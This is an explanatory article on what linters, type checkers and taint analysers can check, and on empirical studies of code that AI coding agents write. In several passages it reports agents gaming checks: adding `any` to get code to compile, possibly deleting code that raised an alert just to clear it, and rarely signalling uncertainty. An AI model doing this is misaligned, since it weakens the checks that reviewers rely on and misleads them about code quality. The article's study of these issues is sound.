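# Auditing AI-written code: what linters and static analysis can and cannot check when agents write the software

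## How do linters, type checkers and static analysers check code?

Static analysis examines source code for faults without running it. Its best-known early tool was lint, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Labs in 1978 to find suspicious constructs in C programs. Today, a *linter* is any static analyser that applies many small rules to source code. A *type checker* is narrower and stricter. It verifies that a program uses each value only as the value's type allows, which rules out errors such as multiplying a customer's name by three. Other static analysers look for security holes by tracing how outside data could reach an operation where it does harm. Testing, by contrast, runs the program and observes the result.

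People built these tools to check human-written code. A growing share of code now comes from *coding agents*, AI systems that read a repository (a project's stored files and their history), edit the files and run commands with little supervision. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated security checks become necessary as projects take in generated code with less human review. How much such a check can establish depends on what the analyser extracts from the code, which varies a good deal between tools.

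### From source text to alert

ESLint is an open-source linter for JavaScript. Its core takes source text and a configuration and returns a list of problems, according to ESLint's *Architecture*.

The first step is parsing. A parser reads the characters and works out their grammatical structure, much as a schoolchild parses a sentence, and the result is a *syntax tree*. ESLint's default parser is called Espree. For the tiny program `1 + 2;` the tree in ESLint's *Glossary* looks roughly like this:

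```
ExpressionStatement
└─ BinaryExpression    operator: +
   ├─ Literal          value: 1
   └─ Literal          value: 2
```

Each item is a *node*, which records its line and column so that the linter can later report where a problem is. Extra spaces and line breaks generally leave the tree unchanged. A different tool, a *formatter*, rearranges spaces and line breaks.

Next, ESLint walks the tree from the top down. It emits an event named after the node's type when it enters each node, and a second event when it leaves the node after visiting those below it. A rule is a small piece of code that subscribes to some of these events. A rule against `eval`, a function that runs a string of text as a program, subscribes to function calls and reports any that call a function named `eval`. A rule against overlong functions needs both events because it starts a count when ESLint enters a function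 and reads the count when ESLint leaves.

Each report is an *alert* (a violation in ESLint's terminology), with a message and a range in the source. Some rules also attach an edit. ESLint distinguishes a *fix*, which should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, from a *suggestion*, which may change it. For example, replacing `==` with `===` can change behaviour because `0 == ""` is true in JavaScript and `0 === ""` is false. Users can apply fixes from the command line, but according to ESLint's *Core Concepts*, suggestions are available only through an editor, where somebody has to accept them.

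A rule in this design receives a syntax tree and a little context. ESLint does not allow rules to read from the file system, so a rule cannot open another file to check what a function defined there does. This keeps rules simple but limits which faults they can find.

### A missing `await`

Take a shop's checkout code, in TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of JavaScript with types:

```ts
import { saveOrder, type Order } from "./orders";
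import { sendReceipt } from "./mail";

export async function checkout(order: Order) {
  saveOrder(order);
  await sendReceipt(order);
}
```

Writing to a database takes time, so `saveOrder` immediately returns a *promise*, an object that stands for a future result. The keyword `await` makes the surrounding function wait for that result. The programmer wrote `await` before `sendReceipt` but forgot it before `saveOrder`, so the customer may get a receipt for an order that the database rejected, and no code here handles the rejection.

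The syntax tree of the faulty line is this:

```
ExpressionStatement
└─ CallExpression
   ├─ callee:     Identifier  saveOrder
   └─ arguments:  Identifier  order
```

The tree for `saveOrder(order);` differs only by one name from the tree for `printOrder(order);`, which might be correct. The `saveOrder` call is wrong because of what the function returns, and that information is in `orders.ts`. A rule could guess from the function's name, but many of its guesses would be wrong. Goldberg explains in *Typed Linting* that each file's tree contains information only about that file, so a rule that relies on the tree cannot analyse imported code. Goldberg maintains typescript-eslint, the project that lets ESLint rules query the TypeScript compiler.

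That compiler, `tsc`, does follow the import. It finds in `orders.ts` that `saveOrder` returns a `Promise<void>` and records this type for the call. It still raises no error, because TypeScript allows a statement to discard a value of any type, including a promise.

The typed lint rule *no-floating-promises*, from typescript-eslint, catches this mistake. For each expression that stands alone as a statement, it gets the type from the compiler. If the type is a promise, the rule checks whether the code uses `await` on it, returns it, attaches a handler for failure, or puts the keyword `void` in front. The line in `checkout` does none of these, so the rule reports it. Adding `void` would silence the rule without fixing the bug. The keyword records that the programmer meant not to wait, but the rule can't check whether that was the right decision.

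### What a type checker proves

When `tsc` accepts a program, it has checked every use of every value against the value's type, on all paths through the code, including those no test has run. If `saveOrder` requires an `Order`, no caller passes it a `Customer` of a different shape. A test suite cannot give that assurance because it covers only the cases somebody thought of.

This assurance holds only if the types are true, and TypeScript's `any` type removes the check. The compiler lets code use a value of type `any` anywhere and do anything with it. Anything the code reads from such a value is also `any`, so more of the program goes unchecked. This can happen even when the word `any` appears nowhere in the code, because `JSON.parse`, the standard function for turning received text into data, returns that type. Goldberg gives the example of a function that parses some text, looks up a key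 in the result and declares that it returns a string. If the key is missing, the function returns `undefined`, but the compiler still accepts the declaration. The program then crashes when the caller tries to convert the supposed string to capitals.

A wrong setting can have the same effect. According to typescript-eslint's *Typed Linting*, a type becomes `any` if it comes from a file that the project's configuration leaves out. If this had happened to `saveOrder`, a rule looking for a promise would have found only `any`. A separate family of rules, whose names begin with `no-unsafe`, reports risky uses of `any`, so a linter can catch some of the problems that the type checker misses.

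Some TypeScript programs crash even though they never use `any`. Goldberg shows that a program can detach the `getItem` function from the browser's local storage and call it alone. TypeScript allows the call, but the browser rejects it when the program runs. Types also describe only the kind of value, not its purpose. A function that adds a discount instead of subtracting it therefore passes the type checker, because the result is a number either way.

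### Biome, a linter that infers types

Biome is an open-source linter and formatter for web languages that competes with ESLint. It can now catch a missing `await` in some cases. It does not replace the type checker, though the new feature has caused some confusion about this. Before version 2.0 came out, Biome announced that the web company Vercel would fund the work. The same announcement said that Biome would not replace the type checker and told users to keep using `tsc`.

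A type checker must establish that the types in a program agree with one another, while Biome *infers* types. It works out the probable type of an expression from the surrounding code and lets a rule act on the result without proving it correct. According to *Domains*, part of Biome's current documentation, turning on a rule from the "types" group makes Biome scan the entire project and start its inference engine.

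Goldberg argues that even a partial rebuild of TypeScript for linting would need a substantial portion of the compiler's logic, including the tricky part that decides whether one type fits where another is expected. Biome's release notes partly support this. Biome had to make its type-aware rules more accurate for functions that one file re-exports from another, which is common in large projects. Biome's *Version History* records that in release 2.6.8 the engine began evaluating conditional types, which pick one of two types depending on a third, instead of lumping both branches together. Vercel's *Stress testing Biome's noFloatingPromises lint rule* collects harder cases, such as a promise that the program has frozen against changes, which wraps the promise's type in another type, though Vercel admits that at least some of them are contrived.

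The absence of an alert on a call therefore means something slightly different in each tool. With typescript-eslint, the compiler has supplied the type, whereas Biome may raise no alert because its inference failed to determine the type. This gap has been narrowing from release to release, and it may well be small for ordinary code like the checkout function.

### Following a value through the program

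Types do not help with the next fault. The same shop lets customers look up their orders, and an agent has spread the code over three files:

```ts
// routes.ts
app.get("/orders", async (req, res) => {
  res.json(await findOrders(String(req.query.customer)));
});

// orders.ts
export function findOrders(name: string) {
  return runQuery("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'");
}

// db.ts
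export function runQuery(sql: string) {
  return connection.query(sql);
}
```

The value `req.query.customer` comes from the requested web address, so the visitor chooses it. If a visitor sends `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the input closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's orders. This is called *SQL injection*, after SQL, the language of the query. Each file looks ordinary when read alone, and all the types are correct because the malicious input is a string, just as a real name would be.

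To find the hole, an analyser has to know where a value came from. It first builds a *control-flow graph*, a map of the orders in which statements can run, with a fork at every condition and a loop back at every repetition. It then runs *data-flow analysis*, which computes what the variables might hold at each point in the program and passes this information along the graph until nothing changes. Carlsen-Phelan's *Linting is not all you need* illustrates the difference between the syntax tree and the graph with a database connection that starts out as null and gets its value inside a block that may fail. The tree shows that the program declares the variable and later uses it, while the graph also shows the path through the failure, on which the variable is still null when the program uses it.

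*Taint analysis* is data-flow analysis that checks whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. It needs a list of *sources*, where untrusted data enters, a list of *sinks*, where such data does harm, and a list of operations that make data safe. In the shop's code, the analyser marks `req.query.customer` as tainted. The value enters `findOrders` as `name` and stays tainted. Joining a tainted string to a clean one gives a tainted string, so the whole query is tainted when it reaches `runQuery` and then `connection.query`, which is on the list of sinks. The analyser raises an alert and can show the route the data took. The fix is to send the query and the customer's name to the database separately, so that the database never reads the name as part of the command.

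The route can be very long. Carlsen-Phelan describes a real vulnerability in OpenAPI Generator, a tool that writes client code for web services. SonarQube traced a folder name through 28 steps across several classes, from a web request to code, in a different source file, that read and deleted files.

Semgrep, CodeQL and SonarQube appear often in work on the security of generated code, and they differ in how far they can follow data through a program. Semgrep's rules are patterns written in the syntax of the target language, with wildcards that match anything. Lunghi and colleagues class it with the lighter tools, though it also has a taint mode. Traditionally, the free engine's taint analysis has stopped at the end of a function, while the paid engine's has continued into other functions and files. CodeQL, which belongs to GitHub, loads code into a relational database and finds faults by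 querying it. It performs data-flow and taint analysis across functions. SonarQube, a commercial platform from Sonar, runs ESLint's engine for its simpler JavaScript and TypeScript rules and adds control-flow, data-flow and project-wide taint analysis.

Typed ESLint rules and Biome's project-wide rules both use information from other files, so Carlsen-Phelan, writing for Sonar, overstates the case in claiming that every major linter works on the syntax tree of a single file. The claim is true of Ruff, the Python linter in the article's main example. A narrower claim still holds for the other linters, because a rule that has the type of a value from another file has no record of who supplied the value.

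### Why every analyser makes mistakes

A *false positive* is an alert where there is no fault, and a *false negative* is a fault that raises no alert. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop, and Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. An analyser that tries to answer such a question and always finishes must therefore be wrong about some programs, and its designers can only choose which of the two errors to favour.

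A rule can also match its pattern correctly and still be wrong about whether the code is faulty. Lunghi and colleagues describe a Semgrep rule that reports any Python web server that accepts connections from every network address. This is often careless, but the specification in one of their benchmarks requires it because the tests could not otherwise reach the server. Taint analysis has the same weakness when it uses fixed lists of sources and sinks, which don't account for what an application is for. Lunghi and colleagues cite research showing that FlowDroid, an established taint analyser, both raised false alarms and missed real faults for this reason.

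*Precision* and *recall* measure false alarms and missed faults separately. If an analyser reports *T* real faults and *F* false ones, and misses *M*, its precision is T / (T + F) and its recall is T / (T + M). High precision makes an alert more trustworthy, and high recall does the same for a clean report.

The Biome project puts avoiding false positives ahead of catching every fault. A false positive wastes a developer's time in working out that nothing is wrong, whereas a false negative leaves the developer no worse off than without the rule. By this reasoning, a rule that has no false positives but misses a fifth of the faults (a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8) still delivers 80% of the value of a perfect one. This argument works well for a tool that helps somebody who is reading the code anyway. It is weaker if a clean report becomes the reason for *not* reading the code, because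 the harm from a false negative is then whatever harm the missed fault causes.

Security tools tend to lean the other way, towards false positives. Carlsen-Phelan notes that the makers of eslint-plugin-security warn that it finds many false positives, which a human has to sort out. Sources disagree about how well the deeper analysers do. Sonar puts SonarQube's false positive rate at 3.2%, based on 137 million issues that users reviewed in 2025. Lunghi and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that most security analysers have high false positive rates, and that the results of Semgrep and CodeQL on code from language models often differ from the judgements of human experts. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Sonar's figure comes from the vendor, averages over all kinds of rule, and counts only issues that a user reviewed. It also doesn't measure recall.

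The trade-off shifts when an analyser has more information. Sonar reports that when it replaced simpler rules with an engine that follows data between functions, it found 14 times as many real divisions by zero and raised 113 times fewer false alarms about null values. This analysis takes more computation, as does typed linting, which Goldberg concedes slows a linter to roughly the speed of type checking.

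### Which rules run

An analyser checks only what its configuration turns on. Biome's *Linter* has 880 rules and enables a recommended subset by default. It enables further rules automatically when the project uses a matching library. New rules go in a group called the nursery, which users of stable releases must enable explicitly, either as a whole or rule by rule.

Whether a linter reports the missing `await` depends on how it is configured. ESLint with only its own recommended rules raises no alert on `saveOrder(order);`, because none of those rules has type information. With typescript-eslint's type-checked preset, it does raise one. Biome has had a rule for this, *noFloatingPromises*, since version 2.0, but the rule is still in the nursery group, which is off by default. If a team switches it on without further settings, Biome reports the problem at severity "information", which never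 makes the command fail. The linter therefore passes in three of these four setups, and of those three, only Biome with the rule switched on reports the missing `await`.

Teams can also write their own rules. These matter because much of what a codebase requires appears in no public rule set. Suppose the shop's developers have agreed that code handling web requests must never talk to the database directly. This is a *project rule*, a requirement particular to one codebase, and ESLint can enforce an approximation of it:

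```js
export default {
  create(context) {
    return {
      ImportDeclaration(node) {
        const inRoutes = context.filename.includes("/routes/");
        if (inRoutes && node.source.value.endsWith("/db")) {
          context.report({ node, message: "Use the order service instead." });
        }
      },
    };
  },
};
```

The rule subscribes to import statements, checks which folder the current file is in, and reports any import whose path ends in `/db`. It is an approximation because it only compares the text of the path. If somebody adds a `helpers.ts` that re-exports the database functions under another path, code can break the agreement without the rule reporting it.

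Custom rules can also use types. Goldberg sketches a rule for a team that has changed the data format of an internal service. The rule uses types to find calls that still send the old format and rewrites them to use the new one. Biome offers plugins for the same purpose. A person or a program must first put each requirement into a form that a rule can test, and this never happens for many faults.

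### How code gets past a rule

Because false positives are certain, every analyser needs a way to overrule it. A *suppression* is a comment or setting that tells the analyser to ignore a rule at some place. Biome's *Suppressions* describes comments that cover a line, a range or a whole file, each with a slot for an explanation:

```ts
// biome-ignore lint/nursery/noFloatingPromises: failure is logged elsewhere
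saveOrder(order);
```

A suppression comment removes the alert without changing how the program behaves. Nothing checks that the explanation in the comment is true. The explanation doesn't show that anybody thought about the alert either, because `biome lint --suppress` inserts such comments automatically, and Biome shows one with the ready-made explanation that the user ignored the rule with `--suppress`. ESLint has equivalent comments, and its configuration can switch a rule off for a set of files, commonly the tests. TypeScript's `@ts-ignore` comment hides the compiler's errors on the next line. Declaring a value as `any` has a similar effect but is less visible.

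Old projects need a coarser method, because turning on a new rule in a ten-year-old codebase may produce thousands of alerts at once. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes how the linter records existing violations in a separate file, which the team stores with the code, and then enforces the rule as an error only in new code. The team can fix the old violations at its own pace or leave them.

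### Where the tools run

The same analyser usually runs in several places. In the editor, it underlines problems while the programmer types. Biome can also apply its safe fixes each time the programmer saves a file, but never its unsafe ones. It rightly treats inserting the missing `await` as unsafe, because that changes when the code that follows runs.

The second place is the commit, which records a change in the project's history. Git, the usual system for keeping that history, can run a script before each commit and block the commit if the script fails. The script runs on the programmer's own machine, and the option `--no-verify` skips it.

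*Continuous integration* is harder to avoid. A server automatically builds, tests and checks each *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that awaits review before it joins the codebase. A rule with severity "error" makes the linter exit with a failure code, so the server can block the merge, while a rule with severity "warn" normally prints its message and lets the change through. Project-wide taint analysis has usually run at this stage too, though Carlsen-Phelan describes a beta version of SonarQube's analysis that a coding agent can call while it is still writing the code.

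## How does agent-written code differ from the code these tools were designed for?

To decide whether a rule should block a merge or only print a message, toolmakers have to guess how a programmer will respond to the alert. Makers of static analysers have mostly made the same assumptions about that programmer. They assume the programmer repeats certain mistakes, which makes a fixed list of rules worth maintaining, and stops reading a tool's warnings if they waste too much time. They also assume the programmer learns from warnings and knows things about the project that no rule covers, such as why nobody calls a certain function directly. Coding agents fit some of these assumptions, but the studies of how well they fit are recent and rather uneven.

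### The programmer these tools expect

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals at one large company and four graduate students with industry experience, all of whom had used static analysers. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but 14 complained about the output, where false positives and the number of warnings made it hard to see what mattered. One developer said he would look at the flood of warnings from his tool and think "ehhh forget this". Nineteen complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to adapt to their needs, and 15 that the tools fitted badly into their work.

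Two of the developers valued the tools for catching "dumb mistakes" early, which matches the assumption about recurring slips. There is less evidence for the assumption about learning. Johnson and colleagues point out that a developer who understands why a defect is a problem can try not to repeat it, but interviews could not measure whether anybody did.

Google had similar trouble on a larger scale. It tried several analysers, including FindBugs for Java and the commercial tools Coverity and Klocwork, but its engineers largely stopped using them. FindBugs had the most success, yet only 35 developers ran its command-line version in 2014, and 20 of those ran it only once. In *Tricorder* (2015), Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues blame false positives, problems of scale and poor integration with the engineers' work. Google built the Tricorder platform in response. It shows alerts as comments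 in code review, where engineers were already reading each other's changes, and when the paper was published it produced about 93,000 results a day.

Its designers used an unusual definition of error, the *effective false positive*, which is any alert the user chooses not to act on, whether or not the code is faulty. In an example from Google's book on software engineering, an analyser flags every call to `contains`, a method of Java's hash tables that looks for a value, because programmers often call it when they mean to look for a key. If the programmer did mean the value, the alert is wrong, but he or she may still switch to the clearer name `containsValue`, in which case the alert isn't an effective false positive. A correct alert does count as one if the programmer doesn't understand the fault and leaves it in place.

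Google kept this rate below 10% for alerts in code review. For checks that break the build, the rate had to be essentially zero, and the checks had to add less than 5% to compile time. Google also made other allowances for the engineers reading the alerts. Most analyses showed alerts only on changed lines by default, and they had to finish within five to ten minutes because an engineer might be waiting. For one analyser, 75% of the bug reports from Tricorder's users came from misreading the alert's wording, so the remedy was to rewrite the message or link to an explanation. In a Google survey, developers were twice as likely to call an error a significant bug if the compiler had stopped them as they were if somebody had sent them a fix for code they had already submitted.

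Facebook, which makes the analyser Infer, took a similar approach. According to TechBeacon, both companies put analysis into code review and continuous integration, and static analysis came to detect over 40% of the severe security bugs at Facebook.

These limits reflect human patience, and the effective false positive rate depends on who reads the alert. If an agent must clear every alert before it finishes, it acts on all of them, so the rate falls to zero however poor the rules are. The agent then makes unnecessary edits in response to wrong alerts, and may even delete the code that raised an alert. A team that measured its analyser by Google's standard would see a large improvement, but precision, which depends on whether the fault is real, would be unchanged.

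Tricorder also drew on engineers' knowledge of their own projects by letting any team contribute checks. Sadowski and colleagues argue that no single team knows enough to write every check a company needs. A team that maintained a C++ library, for instance, could write checks for its correct use. Google could disable a check if its results annoyed developers or if nobody fixed the bugs reported in the check itself.

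### Alerts that people overrule

Programmers also use what they know to overrule alerts, and suppression comments record these decisions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, searched 46 popular open-source Python projects that use the linter Pylint. In about 6.7 million lines of code, they found 7,357 suppressions, roughly one for every 900 lines. Fourteen projects had none, and one had 3,200.

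The researchers read commit histories and wrote to developers to find out why people suppress warnings. For Java and JavaScript, they used reports from undergraduate teams, who had to justify each warning they left in place. The table counts warnings by reason, and a warning with two reasons appears in two rows.

| Reason for overruling the warning | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
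| False positive | 63 | 42 | 53 |
| Developer agreed with the warning but chose not to fix it | 100 | 13 | 10 |
| Unsuitable configuration | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Misleading message | 12 | 1 | 18 |
| Fault in third-party code | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Unknown | 22 | 0 | 0 |

The JavaScript column reflects the course's tools more than it does JavaScript programmers. Half of its warnings came from unsuitable settings, and 51 of the 53 false positives arose because one analyser could not parse `async` and `await`.

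Nearly half of the Python warnings were correct by the linter's standard, and the developers knew it. In 73 cases they were following a convention of their own. One developer, for example, kept a function name despite Pylint's warning because it matched the name in the underlying library, a reason the linter could not take into account.

Such judgements go out of date. In the ten Python projects that Hu and colleagues studied more closely, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer suppressed anything. Sometimes a programmer had fixed the fault and forgotten to remove the comment, and sometimes Pylint's developers had renamed the rule. A leftover comment can also hide new warnings. The researchers found 59 suppressions that later hid at least 184 additional warnings, which the projects' developers may never have seen. In one test file, a comment that initially covered three warnings later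 hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down.

Human programmers ignore correct alerts, misread messages and leave stale suppressions behind. A fair test of agents has to compare them with these programmers, but several of the studies below don't compare agents with people at all.

### How researchers identify an agent's work

Much of the evidence comes from one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 GitHub repositories. The dataset has fuller records, including the code changes and review comments, for 33,596 of these pull requests. They come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

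Three of the studies below draw on AIDev, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate samples. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) uses its own dataset of 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, including 20,910 by people. It covers the same agents as AIDev, but with Google's Jules instead of Cursor. AIDev's records stop on 1 August 2025, so all four studies of pull requests describe agents from summer 2025 or earlier, and vendors have since replaced the models behind them. If newer models write better code, which these figures can't show, the figures make current agents look worse than they are.

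The labels are imperfect too. Popescu and colleagues recognised Codex and Copilot by the names of their branches (separate lines of work in a repository), Devin and Jules by their accounts, and Claude Code by a line it adds to a pull request's description. Users can turn that line off, and Codex often records its commits under the developer's own account, so agents probably wrote some of the code labelled as human. This would tend to shrink any difference between the groups, which makes a difference that remains a little more credible.

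### Do agents make the familiar slips?

Judging by SonarQube's reports, agents do introduce new issues when they fix bugs. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied the 1,210 merged pull requests in the smaller part of the AIDev dataset in which an agent had fixed a bug in a Python project. They ran SonarQube on each project before and after the merge, with the same settings, and counted the new issues.

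They found 1,190 issues. About 89% were *code smells*, SonarQube's term for code that works but is hard to maintain. The most common were repeated text strings (212), overly complex functions (157) and unused function parameters (114). Linters have checked human-written code for all three for years. The rest were 83 security hotspots, places where a person should check whether the code is safe, and 48 bugs. SonarQube gave 41 of the bugs its highest severity rating.

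Cynthia and colleagues studied 1,210 bug-fix pull requests by agents, and SonarQube detected new quality issues in 190 of them, or about 16%. Their conclusion that agents' bug fixes frequently introduce such issues therefore seems too strong. A single pull request by Cursor added 233 issues, a fifth of the total. Larger changes had more issues, and after dividing by the number of changed lines, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the agents, though Cursor's median remained higher. Codex wrote 949 of the pull requests and Claude Code wrote 15, so most of the study's evidence is about Codex and very little is about Claude Code.

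The study also had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how often people fixing the same bugs would have added issues. It covers only merged fixes, which leaves out any that reviewers rejected, and it counts the issues a fix added without subtracting any it removed.

A SonarQube scan also cannot reveal any new kinds of mistake that agents may make. It reports only faults that match its rules, which people wrote with human mistakes in mind, so the mistakes it found were bound to be familiar ones. It would miss, for example, an agent solving a slightly different problem from the one in the bug report.

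Twenty-three of the 48 bugs were calls with the wrong number of arguments, such as passing two values to a function that takes three. This can crash a Python program when it reaches the call. The line may look reasonable by itself because the mistake lies in how it fits with code elsewhere. Cynthia and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models often produce valid code that misuses the functions it calls. However, 16 of the 23 came from Claude Code's 15 pull requests, one of which added 35 issues by itself, so the cluster could easily be the result of one or two bad changes.

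### Security weaknesses

SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in these bug fixes. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because the researchers used the free edition, whose results they say may not fully reflect the risk in production. Other methods give much more worrying results.

*SWE-chat* (2026) directly compares agents with people, using records of developers working with coding agents on their own projects. In 41% of cases, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer committed, which is known as *vibe coding*. Vibe-coded commits introduced vulnerabilities detected by Semgrep at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone, and about 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. These ratios imply that the joint commits introduced vulnerabilities at only about 1.2 times the human rate, so most of the gap appears in commits where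 the person wrote almost none of the code.

A person's involvement may prevent faults. *SWE-chat* partly supports this explanation, since it found that agents rarely signalled uncertainty and that errors typically came to light only when users inspected the output. But people may also give agents different work from what they do themselves. If they tend to vibe-code new web services and write small corrections themselves, the vibe-coded commits will contain more of the operations that Semgrep looks for. Lunghi and colleagues also found that some of Semgrep's alerts are false.

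*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 16,112 file changes in 4,022 of AIDev's pull requests. The study used a language model instead of SonarQube to classify weaknesses, and researchers analysed cases by hand. They found at least one *security smell*, a sign of a possible weakness, in 38.9% of the pull requests. This is more than double the share of bug fixes in which SonarQube found an issue of any kind. The two figures don't conflict, because the study concentrated on files where a mistake has a large effect, and 82.3% of the smells concerned the integrity of the software supply chain, meaning the outside components and services that a project relies on.

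Almost all of the critical smells (99.6%) were hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or access keys written directly into the code. Human collaborators had introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked credentials, so a team that scanned only the commits under an agent's name would have missed most of them. Existing checks and reviewers missed 81.1% of the leaked credentials before the code was accepted. Sakib and colleagues suggest that developers may become less vigilant when they work with an agent, but without a rate for comparable projects that use no agents, it is hard to tell whether vigilance fell or was never high.

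### Code that switches off the type checker

A type checker helps only if the code has types to check. Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked how often agents avoid that check in TypeScript. They used text patterns and then a language model to select pull requests from AIDev that changed types, leaving 545 by agents and 269 by people.

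The agents added `any`, the type that exempts a value from type checking, an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. This is the source of the claim that agents are nine times as prone to use it. The agents also used more *type assertions*, which tell the compiler to accept a type without proof, and more *non-null assertions*, which tell it that a value is never missing. Copilot, however, removed more uses of `any` than it added.

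The ninefold figure compares averages, and a few pull requests probably account for much of the difference. The researchers report an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.32, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. The difference is 1.92, so the spread is about six. Because the averages are so low and no count can be negative, a spread that large suggests that most pull requests added few or none and some added a great many.

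Size also matters here because the TypeScript study counted advanced type features per pull request, not per line. In the broader sample of Popescu and colleagues, the median pull request changed about 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code. Codex's pull requests were about as small as people's in that sample, yet in the TypeScript study Codex used an average of 5.5 different advanced type features per pull request, against 2.66 for people. The samples differ, but the comparison makes it unlikely that size explains the whole gap.

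Lee and colleagues infer that current agents prioritize getting code to compile over sound types. That would explain the pattern, and it would mean auditors could rely less on a successful compilation than they can with human code. But the researchers looked only at finished pull requests, so they did not observe whether an agent wrote `any` to get rid of an error, copied the habit from the surrounding code, or was handling data that had no known type.

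In the same study, maintainers, who decide what enters a project, accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the people's, even though the agents used looser types. The rejection rates complicate this comparison.

| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |

Nearly three quarters of the human pull requests had been neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open. Among requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's, which reverses the ranking. Open requests may differ from decided ones, so the second comparison is also imperfect, but the 1.8 figure is poor evidence that reviewers preferred the agents' code or overlooked its types.

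### What happens after the merge

A merge may not reflect a reviewer's judgement. Popescu and colleagues found that Codex's merged pull requests took a median of half a minute to merge, compared with about 24 minutes for people's. The researchers suspect that these changes were very simple, or that developers had already reviewed them elsewhere, such as in a chat window. About three quarters of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars. Many of these were probably personal projects, where the person who merges the code is the one who asked for it.

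Product design also affects merge rates. Maintainers merged pull requests from Claude Code and Codex more often than people's, and those from Copilot and Devin less often. But Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves, whereas Copilot can open a draft by itself, so some of the weak changes that lower Copilot's merge rate would never have become pull requests with Codex. The figures for Claude Code and Codex are the most favourable comparison with people in these studies. They show that whoever decides whether to merge agents' work often accepts it, but they don't measure whether it is as good as people's.

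To get a closer measure of quality, Popescu and colleagues tracked the code after it was merged. They sampled 1,560 commits for each agent and the same number for people, so this analysis covers far fewer cases than the 111,969 pull requests in the dataset. For each merged pull request, they took the first commit with real content and checked which of its added lines remained unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. They also calculated *churn*, the share of lines in the same files that later commits added or modified.

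Human code lasted longer than agent code. Nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact after three days, and every agent had a smaller share of intact commits at each interval. Agent commits also had higher churn, most of it within the first few days. These differences are statistically significant but small. For survival, the researchers report a Cliff's delta of between 0.05 and 0.14 in favour of human commits. A value of 0.14 means that, in a random pair of one human and one agent commit, the human commit is 14 percentage points more likely to have the better survival rate than the worse one. For churn and deletions, the effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.29.

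Later changes don't necessarily mean that the original code was bad. A developer building a new application with an agent may ask for one feature on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the second will change files written for the first. Nearly half of Claude Code's pull requests also touched documentation files, which people revise for many reasons. The researchers balanced their sample by repository popularity, which removes one source of distortion, but they did not separate fixes from new features.

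Rework can make static-analysis suppressions and recorded exceptions go stale, because they refer to the code as it was when somebody added them. If agents' code changes sooner, its suppressions and exceptions may go stale sooner. Neither Popescu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured this, but the small churn effects suggest that the difference would be modest.

### Knowledge that never reaches the agent

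Limited evidence suggests that agents sometimes miss a project's unwritten rules. Popescu and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis by Watanabe and colleagues of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. Nearly 55% were merged without revision. When maintainers rejected a pull request, it was usually for reasons specific to the project, which a general rule about code would not have caught, rather than for a flaw in the code itself.

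An agent could make up for missing knowledge by asking, but according to *SWE-chat*, agents such as Claude Code ask the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. Some tasks need no question, and an agent can often infer a convention from the files around its change, faster than a newcomer to the team could. But it can't infer a decision that left no trace in the repository, or an exception that the existing code doesn't show.

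Pull requests provide even less evidence about the assumption that whoever writes the code learns from warnings. When a linter flags an agent's mistake, the warning becomes part of the conversation, and the agent may well avoid repeating the mistake for the rest of the task. But the underlying model doesn't change, so the agent starts the next task without that information unless someone has saved it where the agent will read it.

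Suppose a team has agreed that code handling web requests must never access the database directly. A new developer who broke this rule would be corrected in the first review and would probably remember. An agent that broke it could do so again the next day, in a file that compiles and raises no alert, until someone added the rule to the linter or the agent's instructions.

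## Which step falls behind when agents write more code?

Current evidence suggests that human review falls behind first when agents write more code, with reviews becoming both slower and less thorough. Agents add work at every step. Linters have more code to scan, someone has more alerts to judge, and on most teams a person has more changes to review before they join the codebase. Keeping pace with agents therefore depends on more than how fast linters run.

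### How fast the tools scan

ESLint can be slow on a large codebase. Oxlint, a rival linter, is written in Rust, which compiles to fast machine code. Its December 2023 release announcement quoted a Shopify engineer who said that ESLint took 75 minutes to run, so the company split the run across more than 40 machines. Oxlint took about 10 seconds on one machine. Its developers claim that it generally runs 50 to 100 times as fast as ESLint. The developers published these figures themselves, and the Shopify comparison is unequal because Oxlint had fewer rules at the time and none that used types.

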